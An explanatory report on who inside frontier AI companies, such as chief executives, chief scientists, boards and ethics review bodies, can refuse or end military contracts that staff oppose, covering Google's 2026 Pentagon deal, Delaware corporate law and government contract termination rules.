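# Can Chief Scientists and Chief Executives of AI Companies Stop Contracts That Staff Oppose?

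## What kind of deal do staff object to, and whom do they ask to stop it?

Frontier AI companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models to governments, among other customers, and some of their employees object to some of the government contracts. Most of the disputed contracts are military, though Google staff have protested against cloud services for US immigration agencies as well as for the Israeli military. Staff usually object by letter or petition, and they often ask one person at the top of the company to refuse the deal.

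In spring 2026, hundreds of Google employees objected to an agreement to run Gemini, the company's main AI model, on secret networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). They wrote first to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and then to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The two men held very different positions, and the easiest way to see the difference is to follow a contract through the company.

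### How a model reaches a government customer

Google DeepMind, Google's research unit, builds Gemini. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and access to models, sells it, and Google Public Sector deals with government customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and the tools now on classified networks are based on those prototypes. Company lawyers negotiate such contracts with the government's contracting staff, and an executive with authority to bind the company signs them.

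A company can also expand a contract after signing it. Google's April 2026 agreement amended an existing contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google never announced the agreement internally. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had campaigned against the deal for two months, learned of the signing from a group chat. Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, is the fullest inside account of the episode, but it is partisan, and Turner concedes that readers cannot check the parts about private conversations.

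The chief executive runs the company and can approve or refuse any deal it makes. At Google, the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud in spring 2026, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, were also called chief executives, but both worked under Pichai. The head of cloud is responsible for sales and so has the most direct interest in signing. The chief scientist sets the direction of research and usually has prestige and access to the chief executive, but no authority over sales. The general counsel leads the lawyers who draft terms and judge legal risk. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule their decisions, but rarely looks at individual contracts.

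In February 2026, Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian, after Turner asked how to get Google out of its immigration contracts. Turner sent the email, but none of the three replied.

### "All lawful use", red lines and classified networks

An "all lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the company. Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Suppliers normally keep more control. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that usage restrictions are extremely common in technology contracts, and may exclude certain countries or industries, or use by children. The Pentagon argues that commercial companies should not dictate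 how it uses a tool in wartime or in preparing for war. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, Turner reports.

The Pentagon's argument has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. However, according to Platformer, essentially no federal law governs military AI. No statute addresses autonomous weapons, and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. The Pentagon has an internal directive on autonomous weapons, but it can rewrite that itself. Surveillance is the clearest example of the lack of legal limits. Several US laws appear to forbid mass surveillance of Americans, yet *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that agencies may buy commercial data from brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles of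 individuals. A company that accepts an "all lawful use" clause has already agreed to let agencies use its AI this way.

A red line is a use that a company or its staff want to rule out in advance. Nearly every dispute involves the same two, mass domestic surveillance and weapons that select targets without human control. Anthropic refused to drop them from its Pentagon contract, and OpenAI announced similar ones when it signed its own deal. A red line can achieve little if its wording is weak, as in Google's contract. Under the reported terms, the parties agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. Experts whom Nolan cites say that "should not" creates no obligation that Google could enforce. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its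 safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

Classified deployment, which means running a model on secret government networks, adds a problem that better contract wording does not solve, because the supplier may be unable to see how its model is used. When an ordinary customer uses Gemini, the request travels to Google's servers, where Google can log it, filter it or cut the customer off. Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to the supplier. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon has approved the companies' models for Impact Level 6, its tier for secret data,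 and for a semi-official Level 7. Turner guesses that Google delivers servers with Gemini on them and the military plugs them into its own closed system. Google's management has told staff that the arrangement gives access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. That may be accurate even if Google cannot see any of the queries. Reuters notes that work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

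So a company could win a binding red line and be unable to tell whether the customer had crossed it. Anthropic, for example, fought harder over terms than any of its rivals, but according to Turner, its chief executive still does not know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

The staff who wrote to Pichai in April based their demand on this point. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reported that more than 560 of them signed the letter. They asked him to reject all classified work, since harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed but would have preferred a contract with binding limits and an independent auditor, which would still have allowed uses such as missile defence. Staff who object to the same deal may therefore disagree about whether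 the person they write to should refuse it or seek a better contract.

### Timeline

- **2018–2019:** About 4,000 Google staff petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and at least 12 resigned. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance outside international norms, and let the contract expire in March 2019. The figures come from The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.
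- **December 2022:** Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.
- **4 February 2025:** Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.
- **July 2025:** The Pentagon signed AI contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
- **Late February 2026:** Anthropic refused to give up its red lines by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. The government moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work, and OpenAI signed a deal within hours. About 250 Google research staff petitioned Dean in the same days.
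- **March 2026:** Anthropic sued. Dean and other Google employees signed an amicus brief, a document by which outsiders give a court their views, in its support.
- **27 April 2026:** Staff sent their open letter to Pichai. Google amended its Pentagon contract the same day, and the press had the story by the next morning.
- **May 2026:** The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May, named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, Google among them. On 5 May DeepMind staff in Britain asked management to recognise two unions.
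- **June 2026:** Turner left on 9 June and explained why in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, also resigned over the deal; Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported it on 12 June.
- **5 August 2026:** Hassabis gave up the post of DeepMind chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind, reporting to Pichai.
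- **October 2026:** Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported. The Pentagon had planned to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

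### Why staff write to one person

Few AI company employees have a formal channel for objecting to a contract. Liguori, who had signed the April letter, told Bloomberg that workers who raised concerns were mainly encouraged to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. An earlier group of DeepMind staff had asked for a new governance body to deal with military customers, and TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* found that Google had taken no decisive action. Informal channels have also shrunk. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One DeepMind researcher said after the April deal that many colleagues did not know about it.

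The unions might change this. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that the workers want to end the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries. But Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that theirs would be the first union at any frontier AI lab, which suggests that the industry has had few formal channels for staff objections.

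In February 2026 Google left a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software after an internal ethics review. Turner, who was campaigning inside the company that month, seems to have learned from the press that such a review could stop a project. Turner's proposal for contract terms made no progress in the management chain for a week before Turner messaged Hassabis directly. In a company run like this, writing to a named executive is the obvious step, even for well-connected staff. The signatories of the April letter included more than 18 principals, directors and vice-presidents, and about two-fifths of them worked in Google Cloud, the unit that sells the product.

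What the executive can do with the letter depends on whether he or she has formal authority or informal leverage. Formal authority is the power to decide, granted by law, company rules or a written mandate. Informal leverage is the power to influence a decision without authority over it, through reputation, access, public statements or a threat to resign. Pichai had formal authority over the Pentagon deal. Dean, as far as anyone outside can tell, had only leverage, though he had a great deal of it because he was Google's thirtieth employee and helped to lead Gemini. Staff who petition Pichai are asking him to decide differently, while those who petition Dean are asking him to oppose Pichai, which would do Dean some harm and might not work.

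### Where a deal can stop

A company can get out of a deal at four points, and each later one tends to cost more.

A company can decline to compete before it bids, when it owes the customer nothing yet and need not give its real reasons. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018 after publishing its AI principles. It withdrew from the drone contest slightly later in the process, after its entry had already succeeded, and officially gave a lack of "resourcing" as the reason.

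Before signing a contract, a company can refuse the terms or hold out for better ones. Chatham House argues that the most consequential decisions about military AI are now made in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures. Staff can affect the outcome only if they hear of the talks in time, and the April letter reached Pichai on the day Google amended its contract. Each amendment also lets both sides reopen the terms. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its red lines, for example, concerned a contract the two had already signed.

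At renewal, a company can let the contract run out, as Google did with Maven. This breaks no promise, but the customer may be less willing to rely on the company later. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from military work in 2018 and might do so again.

The company can **suspend service** in the middle of a contract, but it is in breach itself unless the contract gives it a ground to do so, such as the customer breaking the usage terms. Google's Pentagon terms give it few such grounds, since a use can be lawful and still be exactly what the staff feared. If Gemini runs on servers inside a closed military network, as Turner supposes, Google probably couldn't turn it off and could only withhold updates and support.

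## Who has the legal authority to refuse or end a contract?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines who can make their decisions. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors but cannot tell them which contracts to sign. According to Open Casebook, a site of free law textbooks, responsibility for management lies exclusively with the board, contrary to the common belief that shareholders run the companies they own. Employees who hold no shares do not even vote for the directors.

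### From the board to the person who signs

A board that meets a few times a year cannot read every contract, so it appoints officers and usually adopts a schedule of who may commit the company to what. A sales director may sign contracts up to one amount, and the head of a division up to a larger one. The chief executive can approve most contracts above that, and the board reserves the largest or most unusual deals. Companies seldom publish these schedules, so outsiders can only guess where the Pentagon deal fell in Google's. Its size alone is very unlikely to have brought it to the board, because the 2025 contract's $200 million ceiling was less than 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The government also delegates, and only a contracting officer with a written warrant can commit it to a contract.

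The chief executive can therefore refuse nearly any deal without asking anyone. He or she can tell the head of cloud to drop a deal, or take away that person's authority to sign. Only the board could order the chief executive to sign.

The chief scientist has less authority than the chief executive. Under section 142 of the Delaware Code, officers have whatever titles and duties the company's bylaws or a board resolution give them, so the title of chief scientist carries no fixed powers. If a customer needs researchers to adapt a model, a chief scientist who runs research can obstruct the work by declining to assign any, at least until the chief executive intervenes. Google's deal gave its chief scientist little opportunity to do this, since management described it as access to existing commercial models.

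A chief scientist with a board seat can vote on any matter that reaches the board, but needs a majority to prevail. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had such a vote when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. A board could also give the chief scientist a veto through a short written resolution that no classified deployment may go ahead without the chief scientist's signature. Boards can give the same power to an internal review committee.

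Jeff Dean had no board seat, and there is no public sign that he had a mandate. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten board nominees, including Sundar Pichai and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, but neither Dean nor Demis Hassabis. Hassabis has since moved closer to Dean's old position. He became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026. In a memo quoted by Axios, he told staff that he was handing over his day-to-day operational responsibilities to "help influence what is to come". Staff who write to him about a contract today are probably asking for his influence, since others now make the operating decisions.

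### Does the law force a chief executive to take profitable work?

Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. This duty almost never obliges them to accept a particular contract, although people often defend an unpopular contract by saying that the chief executive's duty to shareholders prevents them from turning down profitable business.

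The reason is the business judgment rule. When someone challenges a business decision in court, the judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge will not ask whether the decision was a good one unless the challenger rebuts that presumption, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board was grossly careless. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own guide to its corporate law, presents this deference as central to the system, although some major transactions, such as mergers, also need the shareholders' consent. *Megasubsidiaries and Asset Sales under Section 271*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, says that judges also defer to the managers whom directors designate.

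The rule protects decisions to decline contracts as well as decisions to sign them. In the classic example, from the 1960s, Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs, refused to install floodlights for night games, although other teams earned more by playing at night. He thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. A shareholder sued, and in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) an Illinois court dismissed the case because there was no sign of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The same reasoning should protect a chief executive who gives up a defence contract worth a tiny fraction of revenue.

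Directors' authority to refuse a contract has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to preserve its non-commercial culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Directors who have decided to sell the company for cash must also seek the best price. An Alphabet chief executive who refused a Pentagon deal and announced that shareholders' interests did not matter would therefore take an unnecessary legal risk. The executive could easily give a business reason instead, such as losing researchers, alienating foreign customers or harming the company if its model picked a wrong target. No court held Google's directors liable for dropping the $10 billion Pentagon bid in 2018.

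Chief executives face pressure to make sales, mainly from people who can dismiss them or sell the company's stock. Dean seems to have felt this pressure. He told The New York Times that his new company "might make decisions" that were not purely in its financial interests, and Axios reports that he saw more leeway there than at a publicly traded company like Google. He might well be right about the leeway. But a chief executive who claims that the law required them to sign a contract usually had a choice.

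The same rule makes it harder for objectors to stop a contract in court. An employee with Alphabet shares who sued to stop the Pentagon contract would have to overcome the same presumption as an investor who sued because Google had refused it.

### The duty to act on warning signs

Officers also have a duty of oversight, which objectors might hope to use. Delaware courts had long applied this duty to directors, and in January 2023 a judge confirmed that it covers officers too. According to Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*, McDonald's shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of consciously ignoring signs of endemic sexual harassment. The judge rejected Fairhurst's argument that Delaware law recognised no such claim against an officer.

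Under *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), officers must make a good-faith effort to get important information to the board and must not ignore red flags (signs of wrongdoing). A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Most other officers' duty covers only their own area, though an especially glaring red flag may oblige them to speak up about someone else's.

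If a chief scientist learned that the Pentagon was using Gemini to pick targets and that the model often misread the images, the scientist would probably have to tell the chief executive or the board. But this duty to report gives the scientist no power to stop the work. It also concerns wrongdoing and serious harm to the company, whereas staff who object to an "all lawful use" clause mostly fear uses that the clause permits. On a classified network, the company may never see signs of a problem.

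The duty is hard to enforce. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against Fairhurst on other grounds, as the law firm Duane Morris explains. Such a claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to sue before they can bring it themselves. They may skip that step only if too few directors could judge the request impartially. So an officer who ignores warnings usually has to worry more about the board's reaction than the shareholders'.

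### Who could overrule the chief executive?

Whoever chooses the directors has the final say over a contract, and the three companies differ a great deal in who that is.

**Alphabet** has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares carry ten, and class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own most of class B, and in June 2026 they together held 52.7% of the votes. Their share has barely changed since an older shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, put it at 52%. If the two agree, they can elect every director and defeat any shareholder proposal.

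Pichai has one of ten votes on Alphabet's board. A majority of the directors could have told him to refuse the Pentagon contract, and Page and Brin could have replaced any director who opposed this. In practice, a phone call from Page and Brin would probably have been enough. No outside investor has comparable power, however large its holding, which makes it even harder to believe that investors forced Google to accept the contract. It might have helped if staff had also sent their April letter to the founders.

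**OpenAI**'s charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under terms OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General in 2025, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as it holds a special class of stock. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the power to remove directors is not exclusive. Altman therefore answers to a board that the Foundation picks, though others may also be able to dismiss its members.

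OpenAI also accepted conditions from Delaware's attorney general. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain (2026) interprets this to mean that directors must consider only the mission on these questions. Under another condition, a Foundation safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

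These are unusually strong terms. If they covered a military contract, they would reverse the usual argument about fiduciary duty, since the directors would have to ignore the money. It is unclear whether they do, because halting the release of a dangerous model is different from refusing to sell a released one to a particular customer, and OpenAI could plausibly treat a Pentagon contract as ordinary business. The directors who would decide may not be very independent either. Transformer reported in 2025 that the boards of the Foundation and the company were virtually identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board.

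OpenAI is also the only one of the three companies whose board has fired its chief executive. The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how employees revolted, investors pressured the board, and Altman returned within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the formal authority to fire Altman but could not keep him out, partly because the staff supported him.

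**Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation, and it has the most elaborate structure. It went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two shares, neither with any claim on profits, give their holders more control than all the shares that the public bought. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for investors, describes both. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

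If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the founders' share splits its votes the same way as the public's shares. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is one of the seven founders. That gives him a share in the control of the company, which Dean never had at Google, but no authority over an individual contract.

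A majority of the board could stop Dario Amodei, the chief executive, from signing a contract that others opposed. The trust could not do so itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees would have to find directors willing to block the contract and put them on the board, perhaps while negotiations were under way. It is also unclear whether they would want to. Of the four current trustees, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. The other two are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health organisation.

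The trust had less power in February 2026, when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and that power might have mattered most. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board only two months later, when Vas Narasimhan joined it. A vacancy could also remove that majority. In October, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board was empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split evenly over a contract the chief executive proposed, the chief executive would have made the decision. Anthropic planned further changes to its charter for the share sale, so this rule may have changed since.

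Anthropic's employees hold their own special class of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is remarkable for staff at a frontier company to have any formal vote, but Anthropic limits this one to certain matters, and it gives staff no direct way to reject a customer.

Delaware law makes it difficult for objectors to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. The directors owe no duty to the people whom the purpose is supposed to help, so a person harmed by a military use of Claude could not sue on that basis. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave before the sale, 2% of Anthropic would be worth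 $30 billion, but many early employees could meet the $2 million threshold for a listed company. They would probably still lose, because directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

### Why it is harder to stop after signing

This authority matters most before the company signs a contract. After that, the chief executive and the board still control what the company does, but they cannot release it from its obligations.

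The government, as the customer, can end a contract much more easily than the supplier can. US procurement rules let it do so simply because it no longer wants the contract, a right known as termination for convenience. The right arose from the need to cancel war orders when a war ended. The government pays for the work done, including some profit on it, and for the reasonable costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make on the rest. In 1963 a federal court even read the right into a contract for housing at an army base in Louisiana that lacked the clause, because procurement regulations required it.

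A contractor generally has no right to end a government contract because its staff or chief executive has come to dislike the work. If it stops work for that reason, the government can hire a replacement and charge the contractor for the extra cost, and the default will count against it when it bids again. The contractor can lawfully stop if the government commits a serious breach, for example by persistently failing to pay. But standard terms oblige it to keep working while most disputes are being settled, which may take years.

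Suppose a contract set a red line against mass surveillance and the company discovered that an agency was crossing it. Under an ordinary commercial contract, the company might cut the customer off the same day. But the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has used a clause requiring a software supplier to pursue a legal claim if it believes an agency has broken its licence, and to keep providing the service in the meantime. A company that wants the right to switch off its model needs a contract that expressly grants it.

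Waiting for the contract to run out may not work either. Many government contracts contain options that let the government extend them for another year or more on terms fixed at the start. If the government exercises an option properly, the supplier has to carry on. Google could let its Project Maven contract expire in 2019, but when a company has granted several option years, the government decides whether the contract continues through them.

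One important exception is the "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that the Pentagon uses for prototypes and that falls outside most of the standard procurement rules. The Pentagon used one for its 2025 award to OpenAI. The parties negotiate the terms, including the right to terminate, and some of these agreements have allowed either side to leave. A frontier AI company could therefore ask for the right to withdraw on, say, 90 days' notice, or to suspend service when it has good evidence of a forbidden use. The Pentagon might refuse, because commanders would not want to plan an operation around software that the supplier can withdraw. The best time to ask is before signing, and only the people with authority over the negotiations can do so.

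## Can internal review bodies stop a deal?

A review body is an internal committee, or sometimes a single officer, that checks proposed deals or products against the company's principles. Scientists sit on some of these bodies and run a few of them, so review is the main formal way for a scientist with no authority over sales to affect a contract. Google's reviewers seem to have stopped a military project in February 2026, and a Microsoft scientist said in 2018 that the company had given up sales on its committee's advice. But no review body is publicly known to have stopped a general-purpose deal on "all lawful use" terms, the kind Google staff were objecting to in April.

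### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. Most of them were broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, but a separate list named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google could proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three, which had no such exception, were weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Sundar Pichai said at the time that Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

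By the end of 2018 Google had three layers of review. A central team that included lawyers, ethicists and human rights specialists made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. A scientist could influence a review, but executives made the final decision. Some reviews did lead Google to turn down business. Reuters reported that in 2020 Google Cloud rejected a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to, because the system might have reproduced racial and gender bias.

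The best-known refusal from this period came in October 2018, when Google decided not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications make it hard to tell how much the principles mattered. Google was also unlikely to win, since the Pentagon wanted a single supplier and most observers expected it to choose Amazon. Google therefore gave up much less than $10 billion by not bidding. It also said it would have bid for part of the work if the Pentagon had divided the contract. The Pentagon did divide the successor contract, and Google won a share of it in December 2022.

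The 2018 list was still in force then, as it was in 2021, when Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The list did not keep Google out of general-purpose work for governments and their armed forces. It excluded technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and hardly anyone would argue that cloud storage fits that description.

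On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles that left out the list of prohibited uses. Google now commits to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The first item on the old list already let Google weigh benefits against harms, but Google could now do this for weapons and surveillance too.

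This makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the old rules, a reviewer could reject a weapons project by showing that it was one. Now the reviewer has to argue that the harm is too great, and the sales side can reply with benefits such as fewer soldiers killed or a stronger deterrent. The change has some merit, since a flat ban might exclude a system that helps soldiers avoid hitting civilians because it is part of a weapon. But a reviewer who loses the argument about benefits can no longer cite a ban to reject the project.

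Hassabis has told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Alex Turner replied that a company commits to a principle so that it can't later talk itself out of it. Turner is clearly right about the text itself, because the list of things Google would not do is gone.

### The drone-swarm contest

A year after the revision, Google's reviewers apparently stopped a weapons project anyway. The Pentagon was running a $100 million prize competition for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones, according to The Next Web. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* reports that the Pentagon expected the result to "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems.

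Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), published on 28 April, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, citing company records. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing", according to the extract in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A spokesperson also said that Google wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", as BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports.

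The records show that the review came before the decision. This does not prove that the review caused the decision, but it is a likelier explanation than a staff shortage. Google had just put together a successful proposal, and it would be odd for a company of its size to discover within weeks that it could not staff the project. Google also had an obvious reason to keep quiet about ethics, since it was negotiating a much larger agreement with the same customer.

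Staff protest probably did not cause the withdrawal either. Google withdrew about two weeks before its researchers petitioned Jeff Dean and more than ten weeks before staff wrote to Pichai, although SlashGear places the withdrawal after an open letter from hundreds of Google AI researchers. This makes the case better evidence that internal review can stop a deal, because the process seems to have worked without a public campaign.

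The contest continued after Google withdrew. xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had also got through the first round, BGR notes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had entered too, while in its own dispute with the Pentagon. Its entry may be consistent with its red line on autonomous weapons, because software that passes on a commander's spoken orders might leave the choice of target to the commander. Still, the contest shows that the result of a review depends heavily on the standard a company applies. Google's reviewers seem to have objected to a project that Anthropic was willing to pursue, even though Anthropic held out for stricter contract terms than Google did.

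### Microsoft's Aether committee

Microsoft has had a review body for longer than Google has. Eric Horvitz, then a director at Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether committee in 2016, and Horvitz has chaired it, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Its members come from across the company and make recommendations on policy and practice.

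Horvitz, who became Microsoft's chief scientific officer in 2020, made the strongest public claim for any of these bodies. At a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, he said that "this committee has teeth", according to a GeekWire article also published as Cosmic Log's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). He added that "significant sales have been cut off", as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up “significant sales” over AI ethics concerns*. In other cases, he said, Microsoft made the sale but wrote limits on use into the terms, such as a ban on face recognition.

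Horvitz did not name the customers or give the value of the sales, so nobody outside Microsoft can check the claim. News reports also differed on what he meant. Computing's *Microsoft cut ties with some customers over their plans for AI* gave the impression that Microsoft had dropped existing customers. CIO Dive later clarified its article to refer to sales to potential customers, which suggests that Microsoft mostly turned customers away before signing contracts. That would be much easier than ending a contract. Computing also reports that senior leadership was involved in the decisions, so Aether's advice probably worked because executives chose to follow it.

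Microsoft came closest to identifying specific cases a year later, in April 2019. Smith said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force for use in officers' cars and body cameras, because the software would have led to too many mistaken stops of women and minorities. He said it had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of an unnamed country. It is not clear whether Aether advised on either sale. Both customers had described their intended use in some detail, as the Pentagon had with its drones.

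Aether did not keep Microsoft out of military work. In November 2018 the company won a $480 million US Army contract for augmented-reality headsets. Staff who protested the following February complained that they could not see how Aether worked and that it was too weak to prevent weapons development.

Aether still exists, and it helped form Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI in 2019. According to ConductAtlas' *Office of Responsible AI and Aether Advisory Committee*, a third-party record of Microsoft's 2025 report on responsible AI, the office now sets and enforces internal rules, while Aether advises leadership on ethical questions. Staff must also refer certain "sensitive uses" to the office, including those that could injure people or threaten human rights. A scientist on Aether who opposes a contract can advise against it but has no evident power to stop it.

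### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts. The officer is in charge of carrying out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, the officer's duties include "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". Anthropic still listed that version as current in December.

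Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to the company's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and he probably still holds the post. If so, he has a written mandate to review contracts, which Dean is not known to have had at Google.

But the mandate is narrow. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development. Anthropic addresses other concerns mainly through its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models.

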